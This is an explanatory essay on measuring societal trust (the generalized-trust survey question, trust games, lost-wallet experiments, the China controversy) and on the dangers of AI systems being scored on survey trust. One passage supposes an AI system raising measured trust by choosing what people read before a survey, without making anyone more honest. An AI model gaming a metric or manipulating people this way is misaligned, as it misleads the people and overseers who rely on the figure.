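# What goes wrong when AI systems are scored on survey-measured societal trust

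## Trust, trustworthiness and the three ways of measuring them

Societal trust, which social scientists also call generalized trust, is how far people in a society expect strangers to deal honestly with them. Since the mid-twentieth century, social scientists have measured it mostly with a single survey question. Societies with high scores tend to be richer and better governed, which makes a high score an attractive goal for governments and, more recently, for people who build AI systems that shape what others read and whom they talk to. Whether it is a good goal depends on how closely the survey answers track trustworthiness, which is a person's disposition to act honestly and considerately towards those who rely on them, whether or not those people expect it.

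Suppose Peter lends John 20 euros. Bauer (2014), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trust and Trustworthiness*, uses a similar loan as an illustration and defines both terms as probabilities. Peter's trust is his subjective estimate of the probability that John will repay him, and John's trustworthiness is the objective probability that he will. The two can differ, as when Peter puts the chance at 0.9 but it is really 0.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction, calling trust an attitude and trustworthiness a property. If John talks Peter into raising his estimate from 0.4 to 0.9, Peter becomes more willing to lend, but his chance of being repaid stays the same. Trust is warranted when it matches the trustworthiness of the person trusted, so Peter's trust in John is unwarranted.

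In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill called more trust a stupid aim, since the clients of Bernard Madoff, the financier who stole their savings, had too much of it. She would aim for "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", and she thinks polls are poor guides to that. Sensible people asked whether they trust schoolteachers would want to know "to do what?", since one might trust a particular teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill adds that pollsters can easily establish attitudes, but trustworthiness is hard to observe because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. In a 2007 British poll, for example, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. She concludes that nobody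 can infer trustworthiness from levels of trust.

That last step does not follow for societal trust. O'Neill is considering someone deciding whether to rely on a particular bank or doctor, and an average of other people's attitudes is little help to that person. But it might help someone who wants to know whether strangers in a country are becoming more honest.

In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political theorist Russell Hardin explains why writers so often confuse the two. He treats my trust in you as a belief that you have reason to take my interests into account. On that view, people ordinarily gain trust by deserving it, so trust and trustworthiness usually rise and fall together, and people who praise trust are often praising the conduct that earned it. Confusing them does little harm when trust depends on conduct, but it matters a good deal when someone finds another way to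 gain trust.

### The question, the game and the network

The generalized-trust question asks respondents whether they think "most people can be trusted" or whether one has to be "very careful" with others. Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, trace it to the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann in 1948. Others, including Landesvatter and Bauer (2024) in *How Valid Are Trust Survey Measures?*, credit Morris Rosenberg, who put a version to American college students in the 1950s as part of a misanthropy scale. In his version, the cautious answer is that "you can't be too careful". The two answers may not be opposites. According to Uslaner, in *The Generalized Trust Questions in the 2006 ANES Pilot Study*, the sociologist Robert Wuthnow asked about each separately and found that 62% of Americans agreed with the trusting answer and 71% with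 the cautious one. Two thirds of those who agreed with the trusting answer also agreed with the cautious one.

Economists often prefer to measure trust by watching how people handle money. In the trust game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995, a sender receives a sum and decides how much of it to pass to an anonymous receiver. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. For example, a sender who starts with 10 euros might pass on 5, which the experimenter triples to 15. If the receiver returns 7, the sender ends up with 12 euros and the receiver with 8, but if the receiver returns nothing, the sender is left with 5. Researchers read the amount sent as trust and the amount returned as trustworthiness, so the game, unlike the survey question, gives a figure for each. Most versions consist of one round between strangers,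 which keeps reputation from affecting the result but also makes the game unlike most dealings in life.

Network indicators count ties between people, such as club memberships, friendships across social classes and ratings from past trading partners, rather than measuring attitudes or behaviour in the laboratory. The reasoning is that people with many ties have more to lose by cheating, because news of it spreads through those ties. *AI and Trust*, a 2023 essay by the security writer Schneier, gives the example of Uber, where driver and passenger are both under surveillance and both competing for star ratings. Each can be confident that the other will behave well without knowing anything about the other's character. A network indicator may therefore reflect good behaviour that lasts only while somebody is watching, rather than a disposition to be trustworthy.

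### Why the survey question became the favoured indicator

The question is short and cheap to ask, and a great many people have already answered it. A five-nation study used it in 1960, the American General Social Survey has used it since 1972 and the World Values Survey since 1981, and the regional barometers in Africa, Asia and Latin America followed. Uslaner, who defends the wording, concedes that an alternative might do better on some tests but argues that researchers who switched would lose their comparisons over time, including the fall in American trust from almost 60% in the 1960s to under 40% in the early 2000s. He adds that most respondents had little trouble explaining what the question meant when interviewers had them think aloud. Habit has played a part too. In a 2008 review quoted in *Finding Trust in Government*, Peter Nannestad observed that empirical researchers tend to start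 without a clear idea of what trust is and assume it is whatever the survey questions or games measure.

Economists took the answers seriously because they were linked to growth. In 1997, Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer published a study of 29 market economies using World Values Survey data. A trust score one standard deviation higher was associated with economic growth more than half a standard deviation faster. Trust was also stronger where incomes were higher and more equal, where institutions restrained predatory rulers, and where people had more schooling. Membership of formal groups, the network indicator that the political scientist Robert Putnam had favoured, was not associated with trust or with better economic performance. The correlation between trust and growth doesn't show whether trust produces growth or good courts and schools produce both. It also comes from survey answers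 that nobody had a stake in raising.

Current levels of trust differ widely between countries. The table gives figures from Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don't around the world* (2025), which covers 25 countries.

| Country or group | Adults who say most people can be trusted, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sweden | 83% |
| United States | 55% |
| Indonesia | 53% |
| Turkey | 14% |
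| Median of 16 high-income countries | 59% |
| Median of 9 middle-income countries | 27% |

Pew reports the choice as between "can" and "can't" be trusted, with no mention of being careful, so its 55% for the United States may not be comparable to the 33 to 38% that most American surveys found in the early 2000s.

Lin and Gelfand give a reason to be cautious about reading the table as a ranking of honesty. They argue that the question and the trust game both measure a style of trust typical of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies (the "WEIRD" of their title), in which people extend good faith to strangers by default. Elsewhere, people may cooperate through long-standing mutual commitments, and they will appear distrustful in a survey that asks about "most people". If so, part of the gap between Sweden and Turkey reflects how people arrange to rely on one another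 more than how often they let one another down.

### When average trust should follow average trustworthiness

There is still a reasonable argument that survey answers about trust are evidence of how people behave, because people learn from dealing with strangers. They lend to strangers, hire them, buy from them and leave bags with them. They stop trusting if strangers often cheat them and become more trusting if strangers treat them well. If strangers' conduct stays the same for long enough, the average expectation should settle near the rate at which strangers actually act honestly.

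A small model shows what the argument needs. Let $w$ be the share of dealings in which strangers keep faith and $t_n$ the average expectation in year $n$. Suppose that each year people close a fraction $k$ of the gap between what they expect and what they meet with, and that something unrelated to conduct, such as a publicity campaign, adds an amount $p$ to their expectations:

$$t_{n+1} = t_n + k(w - t_n) + p$$

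When $p$ is zero, $t$ moves towards $w$ and stays there, which is the argument's predicted equilibrium. When $p$ is above zero, $t$ settles at $w + p/k$. If $w$ is 60%, people close a tenth of the gap each year, and the campaign adds one percentage point a year, trust settles at 70%, ten points above what conduct justifies. Halving the speed of learning doubles the excess. The argument therefore requires feedback (a $k$ well above zero), time, and nobody trying to influence the survey answers directly.

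Feedback is the condition that researchers dispute most. Uslaner holds that children learn trust from their parents and that later experience changes it little. He points out that young Americans' trust in 1965 was among the strongest predictors of their trust 17 years later, and that 75% of one panel gave the same answer in 2004 as in 2006. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because about half the panel gave the trusting answer each time, so chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement. Lin and Gelfand, however, cite an experiment in which people who had dealt with corruption-deterring institutions in a simulated setting went on to trust strangers more in a trust game. This shows that trusting behavior can respond to recent experience, though not that survey answers do. People also do not always get feedback. Someone who has given up lending never learns that the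 next borrower would have repaid the loan, and Madoff's clients did not know that he was robbing them.

If people close a tenth of the gap each year, about a third of it remains after a decade. Yet Pew found that the share of people who trust others rose from 41% to 53% in Indonesia in one year, and by 13 points in Germany between 2020 and 2025. Strangers in Indonesia are unlikely to have become so much more honest in a year, so something else probably changed many of those answers. Short-run changes in measured trust therefore deserve less confidence than differences that have lasted for decades.

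Even if average trust matched average trustworthiness exactly, O'Neill would not have what she wants. In a town where half the builders are honest and half the customers trust their builder, the averages match even if every trusting customer has hired a dishonest one. Researchers can check whether the averages match in real countries by comparing survey-measured trust with a behavioural benchmark, meaning observed conduct such as the return of lost wallets.

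### Trust in AI, and three uses of an indicator

Trust in AI is a separate quantity that measures how far people say they would rely on AI systems, or believe that these systems act in their interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it apart from trust between persons, alongside trust in government and in institutions. It can move in the opposite direction to societal trust, as when someone asks a chatbot for advice because they expect other people to lie. Trust can differ from trustworthiness here too. Schneier warns that a corporate AI system with a convincing voice and a confident tone "will act trustworthy, but it will not be trustworthy". His term "social trust" is broader than societal trust because it includes reliance on airlines, banks and the postal service.

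The generalized-trust question is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is harder to measure, and how far anyone can rely on it depends on how they use it. Pew uses it for monitoring. It publishes the figures, and nobody at Pew gains if Turkey's goes up. Other people use an indicator as a success metric, to judge a policy or a system. Schneier comes close to this when he writes that a government succeeds to the extent that it improves overall trust in society. An indicator becomes an optimization target when developers train or instruct a system to raise it, so that the system tries many actions and keeps the ones that raise the number. Using an indicator as a success metric can also affect the number, because people who know how they will be judged change their behavior. O'Neill's example is school assessment in Britain, where the incentives grew so strong that they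 distorted the education the assessments were supposed to measure.

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to lose its link to what it measured once people use it as a target. This happens to societal trust when the last condition of the equilibrium argument fails and somebody tries to influence the survey answers. Even a change in the order of the questions can affect them. Uslaner reports that more people give the trusting answer when the question comes after others about volunteering, community projects and optimism, and he thinks this is why one long-running American survey regularly shows higher trust than another. A system that chose what people read in the hour before an interview could use the same effect to raise measured trust without making strangers any more honest.

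## Lost wallets compared with survey answers in 40 countries

Someone who has a stranger's lost wallet can usually keep it without anybody finding out, so what they do with it is good evidence of whether they are trustworthy. When Knack and Keefer checked survey answers against conduct in 1997, they had to rely on about 400 wallets that *Reader's Digest* had dropped in public places, where nobody could tell what sort of person would pick one up. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries and counted how often the recipients contacted the owner.

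The wallets were transparent business-card cases, so people could see the contents without opening them. A typical wallet held a key, a shopping list in the local language, and three business cards with a made-up local man's name and email address. Some also held money. A research assistant took the wallet to the front desk of a bank, hotel, post office, cultural institution or public office such as a police station. The assistant told an employee that the wallet had turned up on the street around the corner, asked the employee to take care of it, and left without giving contact details or asking for a receipt. Each wallet had its own email address, so the researchers could tell which employees had written to the owner. They counted a wallet as reported if an email arrived within 100 days.

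The researchers randomly chose whether each wallet held the local equivalent of $13.45 or no money. Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it, and the money made reporting more common in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where some wallets held $94.15, the rates were 46% with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. Cohn and colleagues attribute this partly to concern for the owner. Employees in those three countries were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it held a key, which is useful only to its owner. The researchers also think that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves, since survey respondents in the same countries said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held.

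Honesty is weaker evidence of trustworthiness if it depends on being watched, as with Uber's star ratings. Cohn and colleagues therefore checked whether bystanders, security cameras or state laws on lost property could explain why employees reported the fuller wallets more often, and found that they couldn't. When the researchers collected some of the reported wallets, more than 98% of the money was still there, so employees weren't emailing the owner and keeping the cash.

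Survey answers about trust are beliefs about strangers, and such beliefs can be badly wrong. Cohn and colleagues asked 299 people to predict the American results and promised a cash bonus for accuracy. Their average predictions were 73% for wallets without money, 65% for those with $13.45 and 55% for those with $94.15. They expected honesty to fall as the amount of money rose, but it increased. A group of 279 leading academic economists came closer, but only 29% of them predicted an increase. However, these people misjudged how honesty responds to money, while the generalized-trust question is about how honest people are in general, which respondents may learn more reliably from daily life.

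### How the trust question performed

The same four researchers later compared each country's reporting rate with eight survey measures in *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?* (Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues, 2025). They expected more trusting countries to be more honest because, as in the equilibrium argument, people should keep trusting strangers only if strangers are honest. The table shows the difference in reporting rates between countries one standard deviation apart on each measure (a standard deviation is roughly a country's typical distance from the average).

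| Survey measure | What respondents judged | Difference in wallets reported |
|---|---|---|
| Return of a lost item | How likely a stranger would be to return a small lost item | 10.65 points |
| Generalized morality | Whether tolerance and respect for others is among the five most important things for children to learn | 10.2 points |
| Generalized trust | Whether most people can be trusted | 9.5 points |
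| Universal moral values | How much fairness and individual rights matter compared with loyalty and hierarchy | 6.8 points |
| Civic cooperation | Whether false benefit claims, fare dodging and bribe-taking are justifiable | 6.4 points |
| Trust (Global Preferences Survey) | Whether people have only the best intentions | No significant difference |
| Positive reciprocity (Global Preferences Survey) | Their own willingness to return a favour | No significant difference |
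| Altruism (Global Preferences Survey) | Their own willingness to give to good causes | No significant difference |

The generalized-trust question did almost as well as a question about lost property, which is impressive because it mentions neither property nor honesty and leaves respondents to decide what "trusted" means. It also did better than asking people whether they approve of cheating. One possible reason is that people who condemn bribery in an interview may be trying to look respectable, but they have less to gain by exaggerating the honesty of others.

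The correlation between trust answers and reporting rates is 0.58. Squaring it gives the share of the differences between countries that the two have in common, which is about a third. Random error in either measure dilutes a correlation, according to a standard formula:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{trust}}\;\rho_{\text{wallets}}}$$

Each $\rho$ is the reliability of a measure, meaning how closely two separate attempts to measure the same thing agree. Tannenbaum and colleagues had a second, nearly identical measure of both trust and reporting for 30 countries, which let them estimate the dilution and correct for it. The correlation rose to 0.69, which means that trust answers and wallet reporting share nearly half of their variation. Since the correction accounts for random error, the rest must arise because the trust question misses some aspect of conduct or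 because wallet reporting depends on something besides honesty.

Wallet reporting rates also improve predictions of prosperity based on the survey answers. Trust answers alone account for 43% of the variation in GDP per capita across 39 countries, and adding wallet reporting raises this to 63%. For total factor productivity, the part of output that capital and labour do not explain, the figure rises from 18% to 41%. Once wallet reporting is included, the trust answers add almost nothing to the prediction of productivity, though they still add something for GDP and the World Bank's ratings of government effectiveness. Tannenbaum and colleagues do not argue that honest clerks make countries rich. But if prosperity is more closely associated with good conduct than with belief in good conduct, a government should not assume that raising trust will make its country richer.

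The trust answers mostly come from nationally representative samples, but the wallet results come from front-desk staff in large cities. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only survey respondents who had jobs and lived in cities of at least 100,000 people, and the results were much the same. They also found that other kinds of cheating were more common in American and Italian cities where employees reported fewer wallets. Their American index combined signs of tax cheating by the self-employed with convictions of public officials for corruption. The Italian one included failure to pay the television licence fee and public construction spending that produced no buildings. So the emails seem to reflect honesty more broadly, not just politeness about lost property.

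Bjørnskov (2021), in *Civic Honesty and Cultures of Trust*, also found a strong correlation between wallet returns and survey trust, both across 38 countries and across 105 regions of Europe. European regions differ less in wealth and customs than, say, Norway and Kenya do, so a gap between rich Western countries and the rest is less likely to explain the whole pattern. Bjørnskov used the same wallet data, so his result isn't independent confirmation. Even so, these comparisons are the strongest evidence that the generalized-trust question measures something real, because the answers correlate with what thousands of bank clerks and hotel receptionists did when they thought no researcher was watching.

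That evidence does not carry over to other questions about trust. The Global Preferences Survey, which Gallup carried out in 2012, asked people how well the statement "I assume that people have only the best intentions" described them. Across 36 countries, the answers had no significant correlation with wallet reporting. With so few countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be significant, so a weak one may exist. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that the item did badly because its designers chose it to predict how much senders pass on in trust games, an amount that is only weakly related to answers to the generalized-trust question. A developer who wanted a survey measure of trust could easily pick either item, but this evidence supports only the generalized-trust question.

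### Countries, individuals and years

A link between country averages need not hold between the people inside a country. Suppose that in country A 80% of people would report a lost wallet and 80% trust strangers, while in country B both figures are 20%. Suppose also that within each country, people who trust strangers and people who don't are equally likely to report a wallet. If the countries have equal populations, a researcher who pooled them would find that 68% of trusting people report wallets, compared with 32% of the others. That gap would arise entirely because most of the trusting people live in A, where reporting is more common.

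Something like this is quite likely, because the survey question is about other people. An honest woman who lives among thieves, for example, ought to give the cautious answer. The wallet data cannot show how common such mismatches between trust and honesty are, since the front-desk employees did not answer the trust question. Bjørnskov notes that earlier studies had cast doubt on whether individuals who express more trust in surveys behave more honestly.

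The data also don't show whether people return more wallets after trust rises in their country, because none of these studies tracked both over time. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared wallets from a single round of experiments between 2013 and 2016 with combined survey answers going back as far as 1981. They justify combining the surveys on the grounds that national levels are fairly stable. Their results were slightly stronger when they used only the survey closest in time to the wallets.

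The 9.5 points are therefore not a reliable forecast of what happens when trust goes up. Cohn and colleagues found higher reporting rates in countries with more education and more inclusive political institutions, much the same conditions that Knack and Keefer had linked to trust. A government that built good schools and courts could see trust and honesty rise together, whereas one that paid for advertisements about how nice people are might raise only trust. As long as few governments run such campaigns, trust and conduct can correlate strongly across countries, but that correlation can't be used to predict what would happen if more governments ran them.

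### Who comes to mind as "most people"

Some of the gap between the survey answers and the wallet results may come from the phrase "most people" in the generalized-trust question. The question is supposed to be about strangers, but respondents decide whom to think about. In *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) asked British respondents, immediately after they answered, who had come to mind. Landesvatter and Bauer report that 42% of them had thought of people they knew and 22% of people they didn't.

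Other studies suggest that many respondents do not picture anyone in particular. When interviewers for an American pilot survey in 2000 asked people to think aloud, 58% referred to a general view of the world and 23% to personal experience. In a more detailed coding of the same survey, 8% mentioned family members, 11% co-workers and 12% neighbours. When Bauer and his colleague Markus Freitag asked Swiss students the same thing, the students often described friends and relatives, or situations such as meeting someone on a train.

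Landesvatter and Bauer tested whether a different wording would help. They randomly assigned Americans to different trust questions, asked them to describe in their own words what they had been thinking of, and trained a language-processing program to sort the replies. They tried the standard question, one about people whom respondents meet for the first time, and one about "a total stranger". Questions that mentioned strangers came closest to measuring trust in strangers. They also asked whether a stranger could keep a secret, repay a loan, give advice about money or look after a child. O'Neill, who asks "to do what?", might have preferred these questions because each names a task. They gave respondents a specific situation, but also seem to have made them think more about people they knew. Perhaps respondents drew on their own experience, and hardly anyone has left a child with a total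 stranger.

The mix of people whom respondents have in mind can change a country's score a great deal. Let $r$ be the share of respondents who think of strangers, $s$ the share of those respondents who give the trusting answer, and $a$ the corresponding share among respondents who think of people they know. The country's measured trust $m$ is then

$$m = r\,s + (1-r)\,a$$

Suppose that in two countries $s$ is 20% and $a$ is 80%. If 80% of respondents in the first country think of strangers, its measured trust is 32%. If 30% do in the second, its measured trust is 62%, even though people there trust strangers no more. Measured trust could also rise within one country if, for example, people saw more of their friends and fewer strangers on social media in the weeks before a survey, since more of them might then have friends in mind when they answered.

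The radius of trust is the size of the circle that respondents have in mind when asked about trusting "most people". *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (Delhey, Newton and Welzel, 2011) estimated it for 51 countries using the World Values Survey, which had begun to ask separately about trust in familiar groups and in outsiders, such as people one meets for the first time or people of another religion or nationality. If a country's answers about "most people" correlate mainly with its answers about outsiders, then "most people" probably means outsiders there, and the radius is wide. In 41 of the 51 countries, it mostly meant outsiders. The radius was wider in rich countries and considerably narrower in countries with a Confucian heritage, and adjusting for it changed some countries' rankings dramatically.

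This is more favourable to the question than the British finding that people who thought of acquaintances outnumbered those who thought of strangers by almost two to one. The results are compatible if respondents use familiar people as examples. They may think first of their neighbours, because they have plenty of evidence about them, and still give an answer that reflects how they feel about strangers. But the adjusted scores are based on a statistical inference about what respondents meant, and few respondents were asked to explain their answers.

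### China's high trust and low reporting rate

Survey answers and wallet results differ most in China. Surveys using the standard question have repeatedly ranked it among the most trusting countries in the world, and *How does political trust affect social trust* (2012) describes China as standing out for its high trust during its years of rapid growth. But it came last of the 40 countries in the wallet experiment, according to South China Morning Post's *Are people in China less honest than Americans and Europeans?*, which noted that the research was not meant to rank countries. Chinese employees reported 7% of the wallets without money. According to Nairobi News' *People likelier to return wallets with more cash, new study shows*, the rate more than doubled when the wallets contained yuan, while in Switzerland and Norway it was above 70%.

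China's trust figure may be too high. Delhey told The Local's *Survey* (2011) that countries define "most people" differently, and that Asia's position changed once his team allowed for this. Heretical Insights, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, a polemical blog post against Western prejudice towards China, reports that the adjustment brought China down to only slightly above Taiwan and South Korea. The blogger doubts this result. Many Chinese respondents did not answer the items about people of other religions and nationalities, and the item about people met for the first time worked differently across countries, so the adjusted score may partly measure attitudes to foreigners. It would then be a poor comparison for the wallets, whose business cards and shopping lists suggested a local owner.

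The other possibility is that the wallet figure is too low. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in ten Chinese cities but also checked whether employees had kept the wallets safe for collection. They recovered about 78% of 496 wallets. They suggest that people in more collectivist societies may see looking after a lost wallet as the honest thing to do, and may see less need to search for the owner. They describe their email rates as similar to those in the original study, but Heretical Insights takes figures from their paper that look considerably higher than the original ones: 22% for wallets without money and 33% for wallets with it. Either way, employees kept many more wallets safe than they reported by email.

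To support the cultural explanation, Yang and colleagues argued that recovery was more common in more collectivist provinces. They measured collectivism mainly by the share of a province's farmland under rice, on the theory that growing rice makes people depend more on one another than growing wheat does. The original authors objected in a letter, whose supplement, *Additional Details for “A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures”*, explains that Yang and colleagues had adjusted for each city separately. All the wallets in a city share the same rice figure, so the city adjustments already absorb everything that rice could explain, and the effect of rice can't be estimated separately. The apparent effect was 0.456 with Beijing as the baseline city and −1.989 with Shanghai, although the choice of baseline should have made no difference. Without the city adjustments it was 0.097,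 which was not statistically significant, and the original authors found no significant effect in any of the 4,400 versions of the analysis that they tried.

In *Reply to Tannenbaum et al* (2023), Zhang, Sun and colleagues answered for the Chinese team that they had measured collectivism by province, not by city, and that a small study could easily miss a real effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who quotes both sides in *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024), thinks Tannenbaum and colleagues are right about the statistics. A provincial figure is still the same for every wallet in a city, so the problem remains. Gelman adds that if the study was too small to settle the matter, the Chinese team should not have written that its findings "reveal" an effect of culture.

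But the argument over rice doesn't change the 78% recovery rate. It only removes one explanation of why Chinese employees kept so many wallets without emailing. Heretical Insights relays another from Zhang and colleagues, who said that several employees shared responsibility for the wallet in 81% of cases. If so, each may have assumed that a colleague would email.

The original paper also argues that emailing is the better sign of honesty. Among the recovered wallets that had held money, the money was missing from 13% when nobody had emailed and from 5% when somebody had, a difference just short of statistical significance. But employees who had not emailed still returned the other 87% with the money inside. In China, then, failing to email is poor evidence that an employee meant to steal.

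People's views of what is honest do not settle the matter either. In Yang and colleagues' national survey, 62% of respondents said it was dishonest not to contact the owner of a lost wallet, so emailing the owner was hardly a foreign standard of honesty. According to Heretical Insights, 85% also counted keeping the wallet safe as part of honesty.

The recovery rate also has a weakness, as a commenter on Gelman's post pointed out. People anywhere are more likely to hand over a wallet when someone comes to ask for it than to look for the owner themselves. Yang and colleagues measured recovery only in China, so nobody knows whether 78% is high or low by international standards. Employees in Norway, for example, might have returned nearly all of the wallets.

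Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs...*, suspected that the problem was email, which most people in China seldom use. They handed in 660 wallets in Beijing and Shanghai, each with a key and no money. Instead of an email address, each wallet had a sticker with a code that opened a page in WeChat, the country's dominant messaging app, where the finder could press a button to call the owner. Employees contacted the owners of about 59% of the wallets, compared with 7% in the original experiment. Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly, because they also left out banks and post offices, used only two cities, and put extra messages on many of the stickers. They had no comparison group of wallets with email addresses, so they could not isolate the effect of the contact method. Still, the rate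 for stickers with no extra message was slightly above the average, at 63%, and the choice of buildings seems unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

Their experiment also showed that something other than honesty can easily affect the result. The researchers had read online discussions in which people worried that an owner might falsely accuse the finder of taking money, so they put a message on some of the stickers assuring finders that the wallet was not a scam. Calls fell from 63% to 47%, apparently because the message reminded people that the wallet might be one. Fear of scams could reduce emails in the same way, and a researcher who counts emails would then record an employee's distrust of the owner as dishonesty.

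Either of two adjustments would, on its own, make China fit the general pattern. Adjusting for the radius of trust lowers China's trust score to roughly match its low reporting rate, while counting safekept wallets or WeChat calls raises its honesty score to match its high trust. Either change would probably raise the correlation across countries above 0.58, since outliers like China lower it. If both changes are right, China is again an outlier, but in the opposite direction, because people there treat strangers more honestly than they expect strangers to treat them.

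The behavioural benchmark is therefore also a proxy. Cohn and colleagues counted emails to measure honesty, much as pollsters count answers to a question about "most people" to measure societal trust. Two proxies can agree because both track what researchers want to measure, or because they share a bias. Lin and Gelfand's argument that the trust question favours a Western style of dealing with strangers could also apply to the wallets, because writing to an unknown owner is an example of that style. Yang and colleagues found fewer emails in more collectivist countries, which one would expect if the argument does apply to the wallets, but also if people in those countries were less honest with strangers.

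Two findings suggest that shared bias is not the main explanation. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that differences in email use were unlikely to explain the pattern across all 40 countries, even if they distort the figure for one of them. The link with tax cheating and corruption within the United States and Italy also suggests that emails track honesty, at least in those two Western countries. It is harder to say whether they do so elsewhere. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe*, the wallet study's entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one replication, by Yang and colleagues, with a mixed outcome.

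The original team had already run into this problem in Japan. According to a statement by Tannenbaum that Heretical Insights quotes, they had planned to include the country, but in pilot tests people took the wallets to small neighbourhood police booths instead of contacting the owner. The researchers could not trace those wallets back to where they had left them, so they dropped Japan from the study. If they had kept Japan and counted only emails, a country where people routinely hand lost property to the police would have looked dishonest.

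## Trust games compared with survey answers and with conduct elsewhere

The wallet experiments show how employees treated strangers, but those employees did not report whether they trusted other people. In a trust game, the same person can send money, return money and fill in a questionnaire, so researchers can compare each person's trusting behaviour, trustworthy behaviour and survey answers.

### Why more sending can leave senders worse off

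In the trust game of Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, the sender chooses how much money to pass to the receiver, the experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver chooses how much, if any, to return. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis in which senders passed on 50% of their money on average and receivers returned 37% of what they had available. If both players cared only about money, the receiver would return nothing and the sender, foreseeing this, would send nothing.

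Suppose that only the sender starts with money, 10 units, and sends $x$ of them. The receiver gets $3x$ and returns a share $p$ of it. The players end up with

$$\text{sender} = 10 - x + 3px = 10 + (3p - 1)x$$

$$\text{receiver} = 3x - 3px = 3(1 - p)x$$

Together they have $10 + 2x$, so each unit sent makes the pair two units richer, whatever the receiver does. The sender gains only if the receiver returns more than a third ($3p > 1$). The table shows the outcome when receivers return slightly less than that ($p = 0.3$).

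| Amount sent | Sender ends with | Receiver ends with | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 21 | 30 |

The move from 5 to 10 would be a clear improvement if success were measured by the amount sent or the joint total. But it leaves the senders half a unit worse off, and they would have done best to keep their money. The receivers collect that half unit and the whole gain from the extra sending.

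Even at $p = 0.3$, there is good reason to want more sending if people take turns as sender and receiver. Someone who plays each role half the time averages 10 units per game when everyone sends 5, and 15 when everyone sends 10. This reasoning doesn't apply when the roles are fixed, as they were for Madoff's clients, who were always the senders.

In real experiments, the expected gain from trusting can be small. Ermisch, Gambetta and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring people's trust*, gave British adults £10 in their own homes and let them either keep it or pass it all to a stranger. The stranger then had £40 and could keep everything or pay back £22. About 40% of the senders passed on the money, and about half of the receivers paid them back. Senders who passed on the money could therefore expect to get back about £11 on average, a gain of £1, with about a 50% chance of losing the £10.

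Senders did much better in the study by Kovacs and colleagues, in which 7,236 people in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Britain and the United States played for real money. On average, receivers returned 34% of everything they held, including the 10 units they started with. A receiver who was sent 5 units held 25, so the sender broke even if the receiver returned 20%. These receivers returned 37%, or about 9.25 units. Senders had expected about 9, so their trust was warranted on average.

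### Survey answers and play in the same people

Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Trust*, started the argument over whether the survey question predicts how people behave. They surveyed 258 Harvard undergraduates, and three to four weeks later 196 of them played a trust game in pairs. The sender could pass up to $15 to the receiver, and the experimenters doubled whatever was sent. None of ten broad questions about trust, including the generalized-trust question, significantly predicted how much senders sent. But an index of answers to the standard survey questions correlated at 0.34 with how much receivers returned, so people's answers about others' honesty seemed to reflect their own.

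Past behaviour did predict how much students sent. Those who said they often lent money or possessions to friends, or left their door unlocked, sent somewhat more (a correlation of 0.22). The students' trustworthiness also depended on who they were dealing with. Twelve receivers returned nothing, and in eleven of those cases the sender was of a different race.

Ermisch and colleagues studied 173 senders from a former British household panel and also found that the survey question did not predict sending. But *Understanding Trust*, by Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales, reports that Ernst Fehr and colleagues (2003) found in a large sample of German households that survey measures of trust were associated with sending but not with returning, the reverse of the Harvard result. Those measures did not include the standard question. *Measuring Trust*, by Naef and Schupp (2009), who designed their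 German survey with Fehr, reports a similar result from a short scale that asked specifically about strangers. Trust in institutions and in friends and family did not predict sending.

Studies with larger samples have since found a link with the standard question too. *Trusting the trust game* (Galizzi, Banerjee and Hortala-Vallve, 2021) found a positive link in a representative sample of 1,052 people in the United Kingdom, and it held after adjusting for age, sex, education, income and generosity in other games. Kovacs and colleagues put the correlation at 0.13. *Measures of interpersonal trust* (Carlin, Love and Smith, 2017), an OECD working paper, found a correlation of 0.11 across 2,375 people in seven countries.

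Much of the disagreement about sending may come from sample size. The last column of the table gives the chance that a study of each size would detect a true correlation of 0.13 at the usual 5% significance level.

| Study | Senders | Link between the standard question and sending | Chance of detecting a correlation of 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaeser and colleagues | about 98 | Not significant | 25% |
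| Ermisch and colleagues | 173 | Not significant | 40% |
| Galizzi and colleagues | 1,052 | Positive | 99% |
| Carlin and colleagues | 2,375 | 0.11 | Over 99% |

The studies that found no link would probably have missed it even if it existed, and Glaeser and colleagues said they could not rule out a small one. The true correlation is probably a little above 0.1. The two measures would then have something in common, but a correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation, so a person's answer to the survey question is almost no help in predicting how much they will send in the trust game.

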